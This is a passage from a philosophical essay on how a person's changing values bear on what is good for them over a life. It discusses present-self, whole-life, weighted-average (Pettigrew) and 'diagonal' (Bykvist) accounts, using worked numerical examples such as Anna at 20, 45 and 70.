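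He describes three more options for currentists. They can say that only desires a person identifies with provide reasons, so a smoker's craving may not count. They can recommend policies, such as stopping at two glasses of wine and not reopening the question at the bar. Or they can point out that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, someone who cares now about their future well-being already cares about their future desires. Each of these helps some people. The policy, though, depends on the drinker not having time to think. If the conversation turns to drinking policies and the drinker considers them carefully, keeping to the policy depends on their present desires, which may favour a third glass.

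MacIntosh instead denies that a fully rational person would face much conflict of this sort. Keeping a desire usually makes me more likely to satisfy it, so rationality usually requires me to keep it. The exceptions are cases where I am more likely to get what I want if I stop wanting it, as when a man becomes attractive only once he stops trying to be. A rational person's later values would therefore develop from their earlier ones in ways the earlier ones support. This may be true of ideal agents, but it is of little help to Anna. People's values can change because of the company they keep or simply as they age, and people who have changed in this way still need to know what is good for them.

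Sobel goes further and lets future desires count directly. By his Reasons Transfer Principle, someone who will later have a reason to get a thing has a reason now to make it easier to get. He compares this to the principle of taking the means to one's ends, since both serve people's concerns, whatever those are. Shemmer objects that in making this comparison, Sobel assumes that future concerns already count among the concerns to serve now, which is the point in dispute. Shemmer also asks how much they count, for example whether agony sixty years away should weigh as much as agony next year. Sobel leaves such details open. If critics say that a view with this principle is no longer subjectivism, he advises subjectivists to give up the label. The principle departs from Sidgwick's formula because it counts future values as well as present ones.

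Shemmer's own solution keeps the present as the only source of reasons but protects some present concerns against others. In his example, Ilya is 20 and about to drive across the country with friends. He knows that they will urge him to speed and that, under pressure, he will underrate how much he cares about not being maimed. So he adopts a policy of giving great weight to his future reasons, and gives the policy something like constitutional status. Requiring a two-thirds majority to amend a constitution in effect reduces each vote for change to three-quarters of its normal value (½ ÷ ⅔). Ilya similarly discounts the desires he feels at the wheel, both when he decides how fast to drive and when he considers dropping the policy, though a strong enough case for speeding could still outweigh the case against it.

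Discounting Ilya's judgement in the car makes sense because it is wrong about what he cares about even then. This explains why ignoring the future so often looks like a mistake by the person's own standards. But it gives a hiker who really is indifferent to his future no reason to be cautious, and Shemmer accepts that the authority of the future varies from person to person.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of case. Agony is persuasive because every self dislikes it while suffering it, and because the hiker merely lacks interest in paralysis and has no opposing view about it. But Anna, at 20, may understand her older self's love of security completely and still think it a poor thing to build a life on. Sobel sets aside, as difficult, cases in which someone's present values are hostile to their later ones. Nagel, in a passage that Brink quotes, doubts that prudence requires anything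 of a person who expects to adopt principles they now find pernicious. So the objection from imprudence is strong against neglecting one's future pains and pleasures, but much weaker against standing by one's present ideals.

### A "now" that moves and a "now" that stays put

Sidgwick's "now" could mean the moment when someone applies the formula, or one particular date. On the first reading, the answer to which life is better for Anna changes as she ages. This is no more contradictory than rain on Monday and none on Tuesday, but it causes trouble when a decision has lasting effects. Anna could have good reason at 20 to cash in her pension and equally good reason at 45 to try to get it back. A trustee acting for her would have to reverse course halfway through. Anyone who could change her values, by whatever means, could also change what is good for her.

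Fixing the date avoids this instability, but the values a person holds on that date may give a low score to a life they would rate highest once they were living it. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would come to want what bankers want. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 to 1 by how far it satisfies Paul's preferences, including his preferences about what values to have. By his artist's values, staying a struggling artist scores 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life on his list and a 20% chance of the worst. Becoming a successful banker with a banker's values scores only 0.3. But once he had those values, he would rate the banker's life 1, the best possible score.

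Suppose we fix the standard based on Paul's values before business school, and he then becomes a banker. By that standard he is worse off, and any chance to regain his old values would be an improvement. Paul disagrees, and nobody has tricked or forced him. Voorhoeve objects that we would be judging him by values he no longer holds. If the standard instead moves with Paul's current values, we would advise him against business school and later, with equal confidence, against going back to art.

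People sometimes try to decide in advance which moment's values should count. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit great estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as his corrupted later self. The older man might say that he had grown up. Brink argues that the younger and older selves belong equally to the nobleman's life and that neither may be dismissed as somebody else.

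A theorist could also judge each decision by an idealization of the values the person had when she made it, as Parfit's phrase "at the time of acting" suggests. What Anna does at 20 is then always judged by her idealized values from that age, and what she does at 45 by those from 45. Each act gets a single verdict, which may be all that a theory of reasons needs. A theory of a person's good needs more, because we also want to know whether Anna's life went well, and this approach judges her decisions at different ages by different standards.

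Brink points out that we can avoid some of these conflicts. Our later values depend partly on what we do now, so a radical can often choose a life in which they will stay radical. But he recommends this only when the present ideals are worthwhile. Someone who thinks that idealized attitudes create value can't check this independently of those attitudes, so for them the advice amounts to letting the present self protect its own opinions.

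### Lewis on who "we" are

The philosopher David Lewis faced a similar problem on the scale of humanity in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999). His theory is roughly that values are whatever we would be disposed to value in ideal conditions. He says this raises several questions, including who "we" are. If "we" includes everybody, there may be no values at all, because perhaps nothing appeals to everybody even in ideal conditions. If it includes only people who respond alike, value splits into value for us and value for them.

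The same difficulty arises within a single life. If "we" covers Anna at 20, 45 and 70, neither independence nor security has the approval of all three. If it covers only Anna as she is today, there is value for Anna at 20 and value for Anna at 70, but no further fact about what is valuable for Anna.

Lewis also considered whether different things would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently. If people had been disposed to value cruelty, for instance, would cruelty have been good? A theorist can avoid saying yes by fixing the reference of "we" to people as they actually are, so that our actual dispositions set the standard even when we describe a world in which people have others. Lewis says that his theory does not quite make value vary with our dispositions, but he adds that "it comes too close for comfort".

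He had reason to be uncomfortable. The cruel people would have fixed the word "value" to *their* actual dispositions, just as we fix it to ours, so they would have spoken truly when they called cruelty a value. Fixing the reference makes the worry harder to state but doesn't remove it.

The point about possible people also applies to one person at different ages. Anna at 20 can declare that "good for me" means what she would want given her values as they are today. At 70 she can declare the same thing and fix the phrase to different values. The rule favours neither declaration. Her position is worse than the one that troubled Lewis, because the people who value cruelty are imaginary, whereas Anna at 70 will exist and have to live with the result.

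### Drunk, grieving or enraged

Few people would accept every present moment as a suitable starting point. Taken literally, Sidgwick's formula applies even to a man in a rage, who might foresee and vividly picture every consequence of revenge and still want it. Theorists therefore add conditions. Parfit requires the deliberator to be free from distorting influences. Richard Arneson, whose account Voorhoeve discusses, equates people's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences they would have for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts and could deliberate for as long as they needed, clearly, without mistakes and "in a calm mood". Since Arneson lists clear thinking and the absence of mistakes separately, the calmness condition must exclude something else.

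Someone then has to decide which moods distort a person's values, and that person also decides at a particular time. The enraged man may say that anger lets him see the injury for what it is. Next week, when he is calm, he may say that it blinded him, but we have reason to prefer the later answer only if we already trust calm more than anger. We could ask what is normal for him over many years, but then we would be consulting much more than his present self. Or the theorist could list the distorting moods, but then part of the standard for the man's good would come from someone else, who was also in some mood when writing the list. A regress therefore threatens the view, because the present self was supposed to be the judge, and we now need another judge to decide whether the present self is fit to judge.

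Starting from a calm moment isn't neutral either. A month after her husband's death, a woman thinks her career is worthless compared with the time they might have spent together. A year later she is calm and wants the promotion again. She may have recovered from a distortion, or she may have lost sight of something she saw clearly while grieving. She has the same facts both times, so more information won't settle which of these happened.

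We need to know beforehand that the man's anger should be removed, whether we treat calmness as a way of choosing the starting self or as part of the idealization procedure. We could look for a day on which he isn't angry, or take him as he is today and ask what he would want without the anger.

Shemmer and the philosopher Richard Holton disagree about whether temptation changes what people value. Shemmer thinks that people under temptation misjudge what they care about, while what they really care about stays the same. On that view, waiting for a calm moment is a way of finding out what a person values even when they aren't calm. Holton thinks that temptation really does change what people value for as long as it lasts. If he is right, a person has different values when tempted and when calm, and requiring calmness favors the values they have when calm. Shemmer allows that people sometimes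 identify with a tempting desire while they feel it, though they didn't before and won't afterwards.

Drunkenness is easier to deal with. Anyone can test whether alcohol has impaired a person's memory and reasoning without asking what the person values, and someone who can't follow a description of two lives can't form an informed preference between them. We can therefore exclude moments of drunkenness because the person is incompetent, without taking sides between their drunk and sober values. Rage and grief may leave a person able to reason, in which case the same test won't exclude them. Everyday moods probably matter less, since mild and irrelevant feelings had little or no average effect on moral judgement in the experiments described earlier.

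For the stronger states, a defender of the present self could defer to people's current desires about which of their moods to trust. But a man in a rage has such desires too, and he may want above all not to calm down.

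## Starting from the whole life

If only present values count, what is good for Anna changes as she grows older. A whole-life account tries to avoid this by combining the values she holds at all times in her life. It could add up the desires she has at every time, count only her preferences about her life as a whole, or average her past, present and future values.

### Adding up desires

Parfit described the adding method in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* and called it "summative". Each fulfilled desire counts in favour of a life in proportion to its strength, each frustrated desire counts against it in the same way, and the total measures how well the life went. Nobody has to pick a starting self, because each period of life has influence in proportion to how much the person wants during it. If Anna longs for independence for fifteen years and then longs just as strongly for security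 for forty, security counts for more.

Parfit objected that desires can be easy to produce. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning for the rest of your life with a very strong desire for another dose. He will give you all the doses you need. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The adding method implies that he has benefited you, because thousands of strong, fulfilled desires outweigh your wish not to be an addict.

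Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends adding. On Parfit's own theory of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, so the injections could not be neutral. If they are pleasant, harmless and always available, the addict is in much the same position as someone who loves their morning coffee. Heathwood compares the wish to be rid of the drug to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a strict religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but a person who can't should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

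That answer is fair for the drug but less convincing for Anna. The low opinion of security she holds at 20 is a view about how to live, but the adding method treats it as one more desire, which enough small comforts in old age could outweigh.

Parfit's other case compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living and offers a few small pleasures a day. Since each day adds a little, the drab life eventually has the higher total. Heathwood accepts that the drab life is then better and argues for this step by step. A life twice as long as the excellent one, and 95% as good each year, seems better, and its total is 1.9 times as large. Doubling the length again with another small drop in quality also seems better, and so on. After about 90 such steps, a year is worth only 1% of what it was at the start, but if each life is better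 than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

Heathwood also points out that the case depends on what the person wants during the drab life. If they kept wishing for the fifty good years, that frustrated wish would count against the drab life every day and might make its total negative. To get Parfit's result, we have to imagine someone who, while living the drab life, has no view about their life as a whole. They reject the drab life at the outset but have no complaint once they are living it, and the later days outweigh the initial preference because there are so many of them.

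### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. In the drug case, he counts only your preference not to become an addict and, later, your preference to stop being one. He ignores the desires you have each morning because you already took them into account when you formed the global preferences.

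Heathwood finds the definition obscure. Wanting to become a philosopher is a large ambition, but it is not about one's whole life. And if a desire also counts as global when it is about a part of life considered as a whole, then the desire for this morning's injection seems to be global too.

Even with a better definition, the proposal would not settle which of Anna's selves to start from, because it limits which of her desires count but doesn't choose among the times at which she has them. It works for the addict because the addict's global preference is the same before and after the injection. But each of Anna's selves scores both lives as wholes, so their scores for independence and security are already global preferences, and these conflict. We could use the global preference she holds for most of her life, but that is another way of combining times and needs its own defence.

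### Why every time should count

The usual argument for consulting the whole life is that a date has no importance in itself. Adam Smith described an impartial spectator to whom a person's present and future situations look nearly the same, and Sidgwick and Rawls also thought it irrational to care less about a later time merely because it is later. *Prudence and Perdurance* states the principle as an axiom of prudence, which holds that at any time a person ought to promote their own well-being at all times. Because people usually can't affect the past, the paper applies the axiom only to times the person can still influence.

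The axiom is hard to derive from a person's desires, because someone like Shemmer's hiker may not care about their own future. Many philosophers conclude that prudence must give people reasons that do not depend on what they want. *Prudence and Perdurance* argues that reasons based on desires are enough, even if a person is a series of distinct stages and the stage that acts now is not strictly the same as the stage that benefits later.

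If the axiom is true, Anna should look after herself at 70. But as we saw with Brink, the axiom doesn't settle which time's values she should use to work out what that involves. A whole-life account also needs the claim that a person's values at any one time shouldn't set the standard alone.

Pettigrew supports this claim by comparing a person's selves to the members of a group. Suppose I have to make a decision for several people. If I rely on my own beliefs after taking account of what the others believe, nobody can complain, because we all want our beliefs to be true and I have done my best to get mine right. But if I rely only on my own values, the others can complain that I have ignored theirs. Pettigrew thinks a person's past and future selves would have the same complaint.

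The comparison is persuasive for future selves, because they will have to live with the result, but weaker for past selves. Someone who thinks the same person is present throughout a life may also deny that there is anyone to be unfair to, because people don't ordinarily wrong anyone by changing their minds about how to live.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's theory is about rational choice and uses the values people actually have. We can turn it into a whole-life account of idealized values by idealizing each self before combining them. The theory uses credences, which measure how confident someone is that something is true, and utilities, which measure how strongly they value an outcome.

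Pettigrew first asks what to combine. One option is to combine the selves' rankings of the available choices, as an election does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions together: to respect every unanimous preference, to give no single member complete control, and to rank any two options only by how the members rank those two. Pettigrew's deeper objection is that rankings hide people's reasons. Two selves may rank the same option first for incompatible reasons, and then their agreement is a coincidence that the combined view need not preserve. So he works with the credences and utilities that lie behind the rankings. He uses the present self's credences, for the reason given above, and averages only the utilities:

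U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is one way things could turn out, including how the person's values develop, and U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the utilities that the selves at times 1 to n would give it. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The value of an act is then the combined utility of each way things could turn out, multiplied by the present self's credence that the act would lead to it, and added up:

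V(a) = Σ P(s, given a) × U(s)

His main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. At present she gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police she will come to value conformity more, and will then give police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she ignores her past, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her future self the rest. The police job then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. (The few police trainees described earlier showed no clear change of this kind, but the arithmetic does not depend on how common it is.)

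One problem with averaging utilities is that the answer can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with two people deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura assigns 3 to a film about the president and −5 to a political drama set in the city, and Noni does the reverse. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind they like, so each expects a utility of 1 from going. If we treat "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, its average utility is 1 and they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds come out at −1 and they should stay at home. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That gives a definite answer, but few people could describe their own life in that much detail.

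### Why an average, and what it leaves open

Pettigrew's argument for averaging is that a compromise should not move further from anyone's values than it has to. Suppose someone proposed scoring both independence and security at 4. On a graph with independence on one axis and security on the other, this proposal lies 5.1 units from Anna at 20, 2.2 from Anna at 45 and 4.5 from Anna at 70. The average of her three selves' scores, 5.33 for independence and 5.67 for security, lies 4.5, 0.5 and 4.1 units away. It is closer to all three, so none of them has a reason to prefer the pair of 4s.

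In general, if a proposal is not a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self, whereas any alternative to a weighted average is further from at least one self. The proof depends on measuring distance in a straight line, as on a map, and Pettigrew defends this by listing conditions that a measure of disagreement should meet. One condition is that if two sets of values rank a pair of items alike, swapping the scores of those items in one set moves the two sets further apart. He admits that rival methods of combining views have attractive features that averaging lacks, and that no method has all of them.

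The argument gives no reason to prefer a whole-life account to one that consults only the present self. Giving all the weight to Anna at 20 is also a weighted average, and no alternative is closer to every self, because none is closer to Anna at 20 than her own scores. Pettigrew rejects the present-self account on other grounds, because he thinks it would never allow a person to give up their current values unless doing so happened to serve those same values.

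He also doesn't require equal weights. A person who had to weigh every self equally could find that their decisions had little to do with what they now care about, and he thinks rationality does not demand that kind of alienation. He finds few strict rules for setting weights, and says those few are more like moral rules than rational ones. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, whether through shared memories, beliefs or values, or because one self made sacrifices that benefit the other.

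Shared values are a strange basis for weights when the problem is a conflict of values. Anna at 20 would give Anna at 70 little weight because they disagree, and Anna at 70 could do the same to her. The table shows how the scores change if each favours herself.

| Weights for Anna at 20, 45 and 70 | Life of independence | Life of security |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
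| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

With equal weights, security comes out slightly better than independence. If the two older selves split their weight equally, independence comes out better once Anna at 20 has more than about 0.37 of the total, which is barely more than an equal share. If she weights each self by its closeness to her present self, independence is better for her at 20 and security is better at 70, so the whole-life account still has the instability it was supposed to remove.

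### Comparing one self's scale with another's

All these sums assume that a point means the same at age 20 as at age 70. The standard method of measuring utility, which uses gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes as in the case of Paul the artist, does not guarantee this. It measures one self's values against each other, but the scale is arbitrary and could run from 0 to 1 or from −100 to 100. Averaging two selves' scores without first matching their scales would be like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one.

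The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose we stretch each of Anna's scales so that the life she likes less gets 0 and the life she likes more gets 1. At 20 she then gives independence 1 and security 0, and at 45 and 70 she gives independence 0 and security 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two lives now tie at 0.5, whereas on the original scales the same weights put independence 1.5 points ahead. Anna at 45 barely preferred security on the original scale, but stretching makes that preference as strong as her preferences at 20 and 70.

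Pettigrew objects to setting everyone's scale to run from their worst outcome to their best. This may look fair because it gives every self the same range, but it lets someone change the comparison just by using their imagination. For example, Michael keeps thinking of worse and worse outcomes. Each one becomes the new bottom of his scale and pushes everything else up, so a lemon ice cream gets a higher value than it had before.

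The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions, complete with their values, and ask which position we would rather be in. Anna could try the same with her later selves. But the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people so much that they can't imagine their later outlook in advance. People most need to make the comparison in these cases.

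Pettigrew's own solution requires less. He thinks a person can often judge that something's value to them has risen since an earlier time by as much as the difference in value they then saw between two things. Anna at 70 might judge that a secure old age matters more to her now than it did at 20, by as much as at 20 she preferred living in a city to living in a village. Two suitable judgements like this are enough to put both selves' values on one scale. This seems the most promising method, but it depends on the later self accurately remembering how much things used to matter. It is also most useful once the change is over, whereas Anna has to choose at 20, before she can look back from 70.

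### Idealizing before or after averaging

To build an idealization from Anna's whole life, we could idealize her values at each age and average the results, or average her actual values first and idealize the average. The order wouldn't matter if idealizing only subtracted a fixed error from each score, but it can make a large difference if the procedure also makes people resolve conflicts among their aims.

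Suppose the idealization procedure makes Anna recognize that independence and security are incompatible, and she responds by giving up whichever she cares about less. We use two ages and made-up scores for how much she cares about each aim before idealization. At 20 she scores independence 9 and security 7, and at 70 she scores them 2 and 8. If we idealize each self first, Anna at 20 keeps only independence, at 9, and Anna at 70 keeps only security, at 8. The averages are then 4.5 for independence and 4 for security, which favours independence. If we average first, the composite self scores independence 5.5 and security 7.5, so idealizing it leaves only security. The order of the two steps therefore changes which aim is favoured, even though the selves, weights and procedure are the same.

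Idealizing each of Anna's selves before averaging them seems the better choice, because it at least begins with people she has been or will be. Averaging first produces a composite with a mixture of attitudes Anna never had at any age, so Noggle's complaint about basing a person's good on the desires of imaginary people applies to it. The composite has this problem even though Pettigrew's rule that we should combine people's reasons before their conclusions might seem to support averaging first, since Anna's actual values are the reasons for her idealized ones.

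### The child and the roller coaster

Richard Brandt raised a famous difficulty for any account that gives weight to past desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagines that his six-year-old son has decided to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. It seems absurd to plan for this now, and more absurd for the son, at fifty, to board the roller coaster feeling sick out of respect for what he wanted at six. Brandt thought that people ignore their own past desires and are right to do so.

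A supporter of the whole life can reply that the boy probably wanted the ride only if he would still enjoy it. Many desires depend on their own survival in this way, and ignoring them once they have gone does not frustrate them. Idealization also helps, because a boy who knew how roller coasters can upset the stomach at fifty might have asked for something else. But neither reply covers every case. When Parfit was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He could have held the same ambition with full information.

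Pettigrew therefore makes a modest claim: it is sometimes permissible to give a past self some weight. He is not persuaded by one case that other philosophers have used to show this. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. It seems that he shouldn't call one, and that only his past values can explain why. Pettigrew suggests that Bill still holds those values but is tempted to act against them because he is terrified. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who was converted by repeated visits to Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in an accident on the way home. Few people would object if Brenda called a priest, because her values really have changed.

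He relies instead on the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but it seems reasonable for her to go because her grandmother hoped she would. Similarly, a person might give weight to the wishes of an earlier self whose sacrifices now benefit them. Brandt's son has no such claim, since he gave up nothing for the man he would be at fifty.

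Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Prudence and past selves*, arguing that people can benefit their past selves in at least two ways and that traditional theories of prudence can't easily accommodate this. If he is right, leaving out the past would be a mistake. But sacrifice is an uncertain guide to how much the past should count, because how much someone has sacrificed depends on whether we judge by their earlier or later values. If Anna gives up independence for a steady job at 20, she will think she has made a great sacrifice, but by her own scores at 70, she may think she was lucky to give it up.

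### One advisor for the whole life

A theorist could try to avoid weights by appealing to a single idealized self who understands every stage of Anna's life from the inside and can say which life is best overall. Rosati and Sobel argue that no such self could exist.

Norlin sets out two arguments from Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The first is that the advisor's preferences may not matter to the person advised. Someone who freely points out their friends' failings may lack the empathy to see how this hurts. The advisor would need that empathy, and would then give advice that leaves the blunt person unmoved. The second argument concerns comparing very different lives. A person can compare two flavours of ice cream without their tastes changing, but a life of sympathetic attention to others requires a different sort of person from a life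 of cheerful insensitivity. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the advisor could find out what each life is like. The advisor could rely on reports, but a report can't convey everything about an experience to a person who has never had anything like it. The advisor could instead live the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how they experienced the later ones. After decades of independence, the advisor could no longer find out what security is like for someone who has never known anything else. Sobel also considers erasing the advisor's memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This keeps the experiences separate, but the advisor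 has to compare them from whatever outlook they have when the memories return, and we have no assurance that they can judge all the experiences fairly from that outlook.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that we could require the advisor to know everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about the options. That makes the advisor more plausible, but we would again have to choose a moment in the person's life, since Anna can grasp different things at 20 and at 70.

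A weighted average handles this problem better, because each idealized self scores the lives from its own outlook and nobody has to hold all the outlooks at once. Some of the difficulty remains, since somebody has to put the scores on a common scale by judging, for example, how much more security matters at 70 than it did at 20. But making a few such comparisons is much easier than completely understanding every life, so Rosati's and Sobel's arguments are stronger objections to the single advisor than to the average.

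### Who sets the weights

Someone still has to choose the weights at a particular time. In Pettigrew's theory, the present self chooses them on behalf of the others. We could instead ask all three Annas to propose weights and average the proposals. If Anna at 45 proposed 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other two proposed the self-favouring weights in the table, an equal average would give each Anna a third. But this assumes that their proposals deserve equal weight, which raises the same question of how much each Anna should count.

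One way of averaging does not assume this. Each self repeatedly revises her proposal by averaging all three, using her own weights. The statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1974 that people who repeatedly average one another's opinions will reach agreement under fairly mild conditions. Anna's three selves would again end up with a third each. But suppose Anna at 20 gave the others no weight at all. She would never move, the others would gradually adopt her proposal, and she would finish with all the weight. The procedure ends the regress, but it favors whichever self is least willing to listen to the others.

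The regress arises sooner with Parfit's global preferences. A preference about one's whole life is still held at a particular age, so when Anna's global preferences conflict, we have to ask which of them to trust. A further preference about which to trust would also be held at a particular age and would raise the same question.

The adding method doesn't need anyone to choose weights, because the strength, number and duration of desires determine the result. But the desires a person has over a lifetime depend partly on what they choose, and this is a problem for averaging too. In the table of Anna's scores, she has the same values at 45 and 70 whichever life she leads. Suppose instead that independence would suit her as she got used to it, so that after living independently she would score that life 7 at 45 and 8 at 70. If only the selves who live a life score it, with equal weights, independence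 now averages 8 and security still averages 5.67. We can't work out which selves to average until we know which life she will lead, but the average was supposed to help her choose. We could include the selves from both lives, but then we would have to choose weights for selves who will never exist.

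## Letting the self who lives a life or period judge it

Another proposal has each possible self score only the life it would lead, then compares those scores. Nobody then has to choose weights for selves who will never exist. Idealization would start, for each life, from the person as they would be while living it. Bykvist (2006) defends this proposal in *Prudence for changing selves*, arguing that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do.

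### The grid and its diagonal

One of Bykvist's examples is a philosopher who could take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living. Whichever she does, she will come to prefer it. The grid below uses his numbers for a case of this kind. Each row shows the attitudes of the self she would become in one of the careers. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral.

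| Self doing the judging | Life as a philosopher | Life as a fiddler |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| The fiddler | 6 | 8 |

Asking either self which life is better doesn't settle the question, because each picks her own. Bykvist instead compares each self's attitude toward the life she herself lives. The philosopher would be neutral about her life (0) and the fiddler would favour hers (8), so on this comparison the fiddler's life is better for the person who could live either.

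The diagonal also gives an answer when each self prefers the other life. Suppose that if a woman marries, she will score marriage −2 and single life 0, because marriage gives her exacting ideals that her own marriage fails to meet. If she stays single, she will score marriage 8 and single life 6. The diagonal compares the married self's −2 for marriage with the single self's 6 for single life, so it favors single life, although she will spend it wishing she had married.

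### Two principles that contradict each other

Bykvist's main argument for the diagonal comes from a conflict between two principles that both look hard to deny. He calls them World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, if someone would prefer life A to life B whichever of the two they led, A is better for them. He then considers this case:

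| Self doing the judging | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| The self who leads A | 0 | −2 |
| The self who leads B | 8 | 6 |

1. By World-Bound Well-Being, A is not good for her, since she would be neutral about it while leading it.
2. By the same principle, B is good for her, since she would favour it while leading it.
3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so A is not better than B.
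4. But both selves prefer A (0 to −2, and 8 to 6), so by Dominance A is better than B.

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. The diagonal numbers are 0 and 6, so B is better.

He has other reasons to distrust Dominance. Someone might detest both lives equally if she led one and love both equally if she led the other. She would be indifferent between the lives either way, yet it would be absurd to call them equally good for her. With three lives, Dominance can also produce a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, the self who leads A ranks the lives C, A, B, the self who leads B ranks them A, B, C, and the self who leads C ranks them B, C, A. Dominance then implies that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

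Another of his cases counts against adding up the scores of every possible self. Suppose the selves who lead A and B both give A 0 and B 20, so B seems clearly better. Now suppose a third life is available, whose self would give A 50 and B 5. A's total is now 50 and B's is 45, so A wins because of a self who won't exist in either life. The diagonal leaves out her scores for A and B, since it counts only the score each self gives to her own life.

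We can compare 0 with 6 without a common scale, because one self is neutral and the other is favourable. Comparing 6 with 9 does require a common scale, and here the diagonal has no advantage over a weighted average. Bykvist thinks we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how much each self prefers its own life to something it is indifferent to, and comparing the results.

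### From whole lives to periods

Anna's attitudes change within each life, unlike those in the grid. She is the same 20-year-old whichever life she chooses, but in either one she would see that life differently at 45 and at 70. "The self who lives the life" therefore doesn't refer to one particular self.

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the grid to periods of a single life. In an example he takes from Nagel, a person has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. The young self scores youth 4 and old age 1, and the old self scores youth 1 and old age 2, so each prefers its own period. On the diagonal, we compare only the scores each self gives its own period. Youth was the better period, by 4 to 2, and that verdict doesn't change as the person ages. This method also doesn't require anyone to judge a period they can't imagine or no longer remember.

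To turn this into a judgement about Anna's whole life, we would at least have to divide her life into periods, which Bykvist assumes are equally long and free of internal change, and find a way to combine them. Addition may not be enough, because people also care about the order of events. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that periods containing equal sums of momentary welfare can differ in overall value.

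We would also have to decide what to do with attitudes that a person holds in one period about things in another. In one of Bykvist's cases, a writer finishes her great work and falls into a coma before anyone publishes it. In another, which he takes from Dennis McKerlie, an artist is too depressed to value her achievements until she looks back on them years later. Bykvist thinks that publication and late appreciation each make the life better as a whole without making any time in it better. How much they count might depend on how long the person held the attitude, how it arose, how closely connected the two selves are, or whether its object has value of its own, but he leaves the weights open.

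This open question matters a lot, because Anna's low opinion, at 20, of a secure old age is an attitude in one period about another. If it counts towards how well her life goes, someone has to weigh it against her contentment at 70, and the whole-life account had the same problem. We can use the diagonal to work out which of Anna's periods was best for her, but she would need more than that to choose between lives.

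### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

Philosophers have had much the same argument about single desires. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) gives a case like Brandt's roller coaster, in which he wants for years to skydive on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. R. M. Hare's version of the desire theory implies that jumping would do him no good, because it counts only "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences", meaning preferences about the time at which the person has them. Concurrentism, the similar view that getting something benefits a person only if they want it at the time they get it, in effect applies the diagonal to one desire at a time.

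Dorsey holds instead that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire. If Heathwood jumps at 40, he benefits his earlier self, who wanted him to. This would explain why people carry out the wishes of the dead, who no longer want anything.

Frederick Choo takes a position between these in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*. In one example, Gary longs to live in Japan at 21, loses all interest in his late twenties, and is posted there by his employer at 30. Choo thinks this does Gary no good at any time. In another, Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at 50, even if she never finds out.

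Choo supports these verdicts with two principles. A person can't benefit at a time when they lack the relevant desire, and they can't benefit before all the conditions for the benefit have been met. Dorsey's view violates the second principle because it implies that Gary benefits at 21, nine years before he reaches Japan. Concurrentism is consistent with both principles but implies that Helen gains nothing. Choo's argument against concurrentism therefore depends largely on Helen's example, and he reports that not everyone shares his intuitions about her and Gary. Someone who doubts that Helen benefits from a fact she will never learn has little reason to give up concurrentism.

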